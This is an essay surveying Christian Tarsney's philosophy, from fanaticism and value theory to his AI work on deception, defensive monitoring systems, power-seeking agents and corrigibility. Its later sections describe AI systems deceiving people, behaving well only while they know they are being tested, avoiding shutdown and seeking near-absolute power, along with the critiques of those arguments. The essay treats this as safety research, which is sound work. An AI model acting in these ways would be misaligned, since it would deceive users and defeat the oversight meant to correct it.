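Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than the certainty of any modest good. Greaves and MacAskill think that objections to fanaticism are among the strongest objections to longtermism. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2025), Tarsney argues that anti-fanaticism, the view that you should turn down such long shots, is untenable in its most general form.

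The problem is easiest to see in a lottery with a million tickets, each equally likely to win. Suppose you start with the same modest good whichever ticket wins. Someone offers to add 2 million units of value if ticket 1 wins, in exchange for taking away one unit if any other ticket wins. An anti-fanatic who thinks one in a million is too small a chance to bother with says this trade makes things worse. You then make the same trade for each of the other tickets in turn, and the anti-fanatic thinks each one makes things worse again. But after all the trades, you have gained 2 million units and lost 999,999 whichever ticket wins, so you are better off by over a million. The anti-fanatic has to say either that the final position is worse than the first, or that A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. One could avoid this by denying that outcomes can always get better or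 worse, but that is hard to believe too.

This doesn't show that fanaticism is true. Tarsney thinks an argument for even a weak form of fanaticism needs more controversial premises. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should instead allow preferences with gaps, so that a person may rank neither the long shot nor the sure thing above the other.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), Tarsney defends a similar position at book length. He argues that rational people can have a range of attitudes to extreme risks, and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. One chapter is called "The permissivist synthesis". Cambridge University Press scheduled the online edition for April 30, 2026, and a bookseller listed the 84-page hardback for release on May 18.

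Tarsney's position has changed less than one might infer from his titles. In 2018 he already thought that rationality permits but does not require taking extreme long shots, and he still does. But at that time he presented dominance as a complete theory of rational choice, while in the practical part of the book he treats it as a minimum that any reasonable theory has to meet. He also described his view as "anti-fanatical" in 2023, and now places it between the two sides. His practical conclusion is much the same as before. He thinks we must usually rank options by expected value, even when that gives a lot of weight to chances that seem small, but that we have some freedom in sufficiently extreme cases.

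### Work with Thomas, Greaves, Lederman and Spears

Background value also matters in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, which Tarsney wrote with Teruji Thomas. They show that the size of the future population can matter enormously even on some theories of value that don't simply add up everyone's wellbeing, if there is also a large enough population that our choices don't affect. If only average wellbeing matters, for example, saving humanity for the sake of a huge future population doesn't seem especially important. But suppose a trillion people we can't affect have an average wellbeing of 5. Adding 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 6 raises the overall average slightly, and adding 2,000 raises it almost exactly twice as much. The average view then behaves like a view that adds up how far each new person's wellbeing is above 5. Adding more future lives therefore makes things better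 only if those lives are better than the background average, and makes things worse if they are worse.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney ask how many of our choices longtermism should guide. A minimal longtermist might think only that some money should go to a few neglected risks, such as engineered pandemics. An expansive longtermist thinks there are many ways to improve the far future, and that this aim should determine nearly all our important choices even after society has spent much more on the obvious risks. The standard arguments mostly support the minimal version. For example, we could show that the million-dollar donation is worthwhile without learning much about how to run a school.

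Tarsney's paper with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, is about whether outcomes can be incomparable. Suppose a life as a musician and a life as a doctor are incomparable, and remain so even if the musician's life is made slightly better. A coin flip will determine Ann's and Bob's careers under one of two plans. Under the first, heads makes both of them musicians, with Ann getting the slightly better version, and tails makes both of them doctors. Under the second, one becomes an ordinary musician and the other a doctor, and the coin decides who gets which.

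The first plan gives Ann a better prospect, because if she becomes a musician she gets the better version, and it gives Bob the same prospect as the second plan. So it seems better overall. But if the two careers are incomparable, no possible result of the first plan is better than any possible result of the second, since at least one person's career always differs between the two. It is strange for a plan to be better when none of its possible results is better. People who believe in incomparable outcomes have to either accept this or deny that improving Ann's prospects without worsening Bob's makes things better.

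This is in slight tension with Tarsney's suggestion that people may have gaps in their preferences about long shots. The two are compatible, because someone could rank every outcome without having a settled ranking of gambles on those outcomes. But Tarsney needs to explain why gaps are acceptable for gambles if they cause this much trouble for outcomes.

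## The turn to AI: deception and power-seeking

In October 2022, Tarsney listed dozens of papers, talks and courses, none of them about AI. His first paper on the subject came out as a preprint in January 2024. That fall, he won two grants from Open Philanthropy, each for two years. One gave him $278,562 for research and professional development in the philosophy of AI. The other gave $885,000 to a project he led with Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, describes the larger grant as support for AI safety research and field-building.

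The project with Knox is the AI+Human Objectives Initiative, a group at Texas that works on aligning advanced AI with human goals. UT Austin's *The AI+Human Objectives Initiative* lists members from computer science, linguistics, journalism and philosophy, including Harvey Lederman, Tarsney's co-author on incomparability. According to UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes*, Knox was leading the group with Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald by November 2025, a few months after Tarsney left for Toronto. Tarsney scheduled his Toronto course on the ethics of AI for spring 2026. The University of Toronto Department of Philosophy expected the Scarborough campus to start a minor in AI, Mind and Society in September 2026.

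Tarsney has kept working on his older subjects alongside AI. Of the four papers he had in progress in August 2025, two were about AI and two were about the theory of value. In October 2024 he gave one talk on whether AI agents will seek power and another on whether morality has any fundamental quantities. His biography on Toronto's faculty page still lists ethics and uncertainty first, then AI, which he "recently started thinking about."

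### Judging deception by its effects

People tolerate a lot of mild deception from each other. A lawyer says she is confident that the jury will find her client innocent, whether or not she is. A carmaker advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Tarsney thinks we can tolerate this because we expect it, and because people are similar enough in intelligence that nobody can exploit it very far (*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, 2024).

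Neither of these protections works as well against AI. A company can use a language model to hold personal conversations with millions of people at once, and future systems may get very good at misleading us without saying anything false. Rival persuaders may not cancel each other out, since one political party could gain an advantage just by getting a better model a few months before the other. We may also come to trust AI assistants far too much. Tarsney says he relies so blindly on navigation apps that they could easily send him past particular billboards. He concludes that we should hold AI to stricter standards than we hold people.

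On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally giving them a belief that you think is false. This is hard to apply to AI, because philosophers disagree about whether current systems have beliefs or intentions. We can't always rely on the intentions of the people behind the system either, because a campaign's language model might send voters misleading messages that nobody on the staff has read. If a chatbot talks people into buying a harmful product, they are worse off whether or not the chatbot has beliefs or intentions. Tarsney therefore defines deception by its effect on the audience.

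Tarsney defines deception using what he calls semi-ideal conditions. You are in these conditions if someone has shown you all the available information relevant to a question and you have had enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move your beliefs further from the ones you would endorse in those conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to your choices. He avoids defining deception as causing false beliefs because a developer or regulator would then have to decide what is false. He also worries that an AI trained to give people justified beliefs might hide evidence about vaccine side effects so that they end up with the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

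Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.6 in some claim and would have a credence of 0.7 in semi-ideal conditions. She starts 0.1 away from her semi-ideal credence. A statement that lowers her credence to 0.5 is deceptive because it leaves her 0.2 away. A statement that raises it to 0.95 is also deceptive, even though it pushes her in the right direction, because it leaves her 0.25 away. A statement that raises it to 0.75 isn't deceptive because it leaves her only 0.05 away.

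True statements can easily fail this test. Tarsney imagines a politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that raises taxes on everyone. Innocent mistakes can also fail, such as an accurate summary of one study that happens to be unrepresentative. That is tolerable if the aim is to limit harm rather than assign blame.

Tarsney's account is harder to accept in cases where people reason badly. He doesn't assume that anyone reasons well in semi-ideal conditions, since deciding who does would require the controversial judgments he wants to avoid. So if someone would reject a well-supported claim even after seeing all the evidence, a statement that convinces her of it counts as deceptive. It is strange to call that deception, though you could defend doing so as necessary to keep AI companies from deciding what everyone should believe.

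Owain Evans and colleagues had proposed a simpler standard in 2021, under which AI systems should avoid statements they should have recognized as probably false. Users could then protect themselves by asking them questions like "Would I change my mind about this if I researched it for a day?" Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough, because people can't question an advertisement and a capable system might discourage them from asking.

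In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (2026), Tom-Felix Berger objects that definitions like Tarsney's group the most dangerous deception together with much simpler and safer kinds. Berger is interested in systems that behave well during testing and pursue other goals later. On his definition, a system strategically deceives you if it causes you to believe a false claim, represents the claim as false, and acts as it does because it wants you to believe the claim and expects its behavior to bring that about. He uses "belief" and "desire" broadly, for any internal states that guide behavior in the right way, so even a thermostat has simple ones.

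Berger's definition seems better for researchers looking inside a model for signs of a plan, and Tarsney's seems better for a regulator who wants to protect voters from misleading messages, whatever produced them. Tarsney concedes in a footnote that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of situations than one that deceives without intending to. If so, a regulator has some reason to care about intentions too.

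### Defensive systems and transparency

In principle, you could measure how misleading a model is by comparing what people believe before using it, what they believe afterwards, and what they believe after seeing all the evidence and thinking it over. But this would take thousands of hours for each model, and companies can cheaply make new variants. So Tarsney wants AI to do most of the checking.

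He calls AI systems built for this purpose "defensive systems". They would flag misleading statements by other AI systems and add missing context. Developers could train them by rewarding comments that move people toward the views they reach after long investigation. This would be expensive, but developers would only have to do it once per generation of AI. Governments could require these comments on all AI-generated content, companies could adopt them voluntarily, or charities could offer them through browser plugins. Tarsney would want a legal requirement only if we could be very confident that the training was politically neutral.

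He also proposes "extreme transparency", which would require anyone who publishes AI-generated content to disclose the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. A reader could then see whether a campaign had asked for something misleading or had quoted a reliable model selectively. Hiding this much information in a short text is difficult, so Tarsney thinks it is more promising for AI companies to keep records of what their models write. This would be much harder to enforce if anyone could run powerful models.

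Tarsney thinks a defensive system would have some advantages against a deceptive AI more capable than itself, because it is generally easier to lead people toward the beliefs they would reach on reflection than away from them. A liar also has to keep their story consistent, while true statements are always consistent with each other. Tarsney points out that Plato couldn't persuade the Syracusans to adopt the political system of the *Republic*, and Einstein couldn't persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons. But these examples show only the limits of human persuasion, and a dangerous AI might need to deceive someone only once or twice.

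This is why he also wants to test AI agents before release. A defensive system could put an agent through thousands of simulated situations, erasing its memory after each one. For example, the system might pretend to be a gullible military officer to see whether the agent takes advantage. But an agent that realizes it is in a test can behave well until the test is over. Tarsney suggests telling agents as little as possible about their surroundings and the system monitoring them. This becomes harder as people give agents more real work.

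In early 2024 he expected that many of the most capable systems would be language models that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own, and that we could use these to monitor the riskier agents. If language models became agents above some level of capability, he suggested, we could use models just below that level instead.

### Power and random goals

A convergent instrumental goal is one that helps achieve a very wide range of final goals. Staying alive is the usual example, since an AI can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. Some researchers think gaining power is another such goal, and that capable AI agents will therefore try to gain power over people unless we manage to train them not to.

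Alexander Turner and colleagues had proved a version of this in 2021 for agents that collect rewards as they move between a fixed set of states. Suppose an agent that mostly cares about the long run can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two places where it could stay forever. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three states, and in four of them the highest reward is in the room, so most assignments favor avoiding shutdown.

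In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney wanted a more general result that doesn't rely on this reward structure. He considers agents that make a series of choices, with some chance events along the way, and end up with one of at least three outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number representing how much the agent values it. Tarsney makes the field's standard assumption that agents maximize expected utility. However, he doubts the popular argument that any sufficiently advanced agent must do this, and his work on small probabilities allows people more freedom than the assumption does.

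Tarsney represents uncertainty about what an agent wants by giving it a random utility function. He assumes that any set of values is as likely as the same values shuffled among the outcomes, that every region of possible values has some chance of coming up, and that the agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally. He assumes nothing else about how the values are distributed.

A lottery is a set of probabilities for the outcomes, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider set of lotteries. Suppose going left leads to outcome 1 for certain, while going right lets the agent choose between outcomes 1 and 2. If no agent values the two equally, half of random agents prefer outcome 2 and go right. The other half prefer outcome 1, which they can get either way, so they choose at random. In total, 75% go right. Tarsney proves that whenever one option offers every lottery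 the other does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose it.

Sometimes the choice is practically certain. Suppose one option gives each of three outcomes a 1/3 chance, and another lets the agent pick one outcome to have a 1/2 chance, with a 1/4 chance for each of the others. Every agent that cares which outcome happens will choose the second option and pick its favorite. More generally, if one option lets an agent improve on everything the other offers, whatever its goals, a random agent will choose that option with probability 1. Money and computing power may work roughly like this, though few resources help with every goal.

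The same reasoning applies to survival, because a living agent can usually get the results of being dead by doing nothing. It also applies to free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Some agents will also take risks to gain power. If an option is better than everything else available, any agent with preferences will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

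Most real choices close off some possibilities and open up others, so neither option includes everything in the other. Tarsney therefore also compares options after relabeling the outcomes. On this measure, being able to choose between tea and coffee gives you as much power as being able to choose between juice and milk. If one option includes a relabeled copy of everything in the other, an agent with random preferences is at least as likely to choose it. But offering extra lotteries, or sets of chances over the outcomes, may not make an option more likely to be chosen. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down lets the agent choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more lotteries, but agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 still go up and those that prefer outcome 2 go down, so an agent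 with random preferences is equally likely to go either way.

### Where power stops predicting choices

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options by which one a random agent would probably choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and gives the other two a 1/2 chance each. Option B lets the agent raise one outcome's chance to 3/5 and gives the other two a 1/5 chance each. The table shows the highest expected utility that three different agents can get from each option.

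| Utilities of the three outcomes | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| 1, 1/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent that is happy with most outcomes prefers A because it wants to avoid the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers B because it wants to make that outcome as likely as possible. The two options are equally good if the middle outcome is exactly a third of the way from the worst to the best.

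If each utility came independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents would choose A. But knowing nothing about an agent's goals doesn't justify assuming this distribution. Under Tarsney's assumptions, nearly all agents might be easy to please, or nearly all might be hard to please. Any ranking of A and B, including a tie, would therefore give the wrong prediction in some cases. To do better, you need to know something about how the agents got their goals.

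This matters less if an agent has a chance of near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no option could be better for it, whether it is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and Tarsney thinks most agents would be tempted by it unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up a lot to get it. So his results are more worrying if you expect a single AI to be able to take over. They are less informative if you expect AI agents to live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power and seeking more is risky.

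### Gallow's and Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow had also studied agents with random desires, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of a paper later published as *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow found that they tend to leave less to chance, keep their current desires, and pick options that give them more choices later. Suppose, for example, that an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others on later days. If its desires are random and it doesn't mind waiting, there is only a 10% chance that today's prize is its favorite, so it will probably wait.

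This is fairly close to Tarsney's view, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a general tendency to seek power or survival. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. Because playing can lead to many more choices, a random agent may be more likely to play than not. Gallow also thinks a world without people might offer an AI fewer choices, since other agents often force you to make decisions.

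Gallow warns that you can define power in a way that makes it trivially useful. Tarsney accepts that his first results are mathematically simple, but he thinks they are still informative because they cover survival and information and show that some agents will take risks to gain power. This reply is reasonable, although his theorems don't establish how large a risk a typical agent would take. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and probably wouldn't work.

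In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also separates what would be useful to an agent from what it will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people. He thinks that showing AI is likely to cause a catastrophe would require showing that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, and he argues that Turner and colleagues haven't done this.

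He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. So either we have an easy way to make AI safe, or we shouldn't predict what an agent will do by counting the states it could reach.

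The same objection seems to apply to Tarsney's results about relabeled outcomes, since a random agent would often find its favorite outcome among the many kinds of sheep-counting. The objection doesn't apply to his simpler results, where the more powerful option keeps everything the other one offers. An agent that enters Dreamland gives up everything outside it, so those results don't favor entering.

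Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling an agent's values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at -100. You could swap these numbers, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have become a robber. AI developers don't choose goals at random either, and Thorstad thinks language models already understand morality well enough to make extreme goals unlikely. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused. This is weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do, since a system willing to harm people would have good reason to give the same answer.

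Tarsney wrote partly in response to a 2024 version of Thorstad's paper. In the June 2026 version, Thorstad cites Tarsney on deception but doesn't reply to his results on power. The two may not disagree much, because Tarsney defends only one step in the argument for catastrophe. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, that they will be hard to align with human values, or that their pursuit of power would be disastrous. He says he isn't sure how much weight he gives to the overall argument.

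He also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. If a group of friends is ordering pizza and each would accept whatever anyone else suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. People may fight over power when they want different things and won't give way. He doesn't work out what would happen if some agents simply disliked seeking power. He suspects that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to enjoy it as to dislike it, so seeking power might still be the more likely choice on balance.

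Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be difficult. Agents built from language models may be easier to align, because we can give them goals in ordinary language and they understand that making dinner doesn't mean cooking the family pet. In the deception paper, he worries that an extremely powerful agent with the common sense of people today could still be a moral disaster. He thinks we are willing to cause animals immense suffering for trivial reasons. Such an agent might be too, and it might be less able than we are to improve its values later.

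In August 2025 he was preparing a paper, *Corrigible Artificial Intelligence: A Higher-Order Preference Approach*. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, even if that stops it from achieving its current goals. A higher-order preference is a preference about your own preferences, like a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Presumably the idea is to build an agent that wants to have whatever goals people decide it should have. A year later, the Foresight Institute's profile of him still listed corrigibility among his interests.
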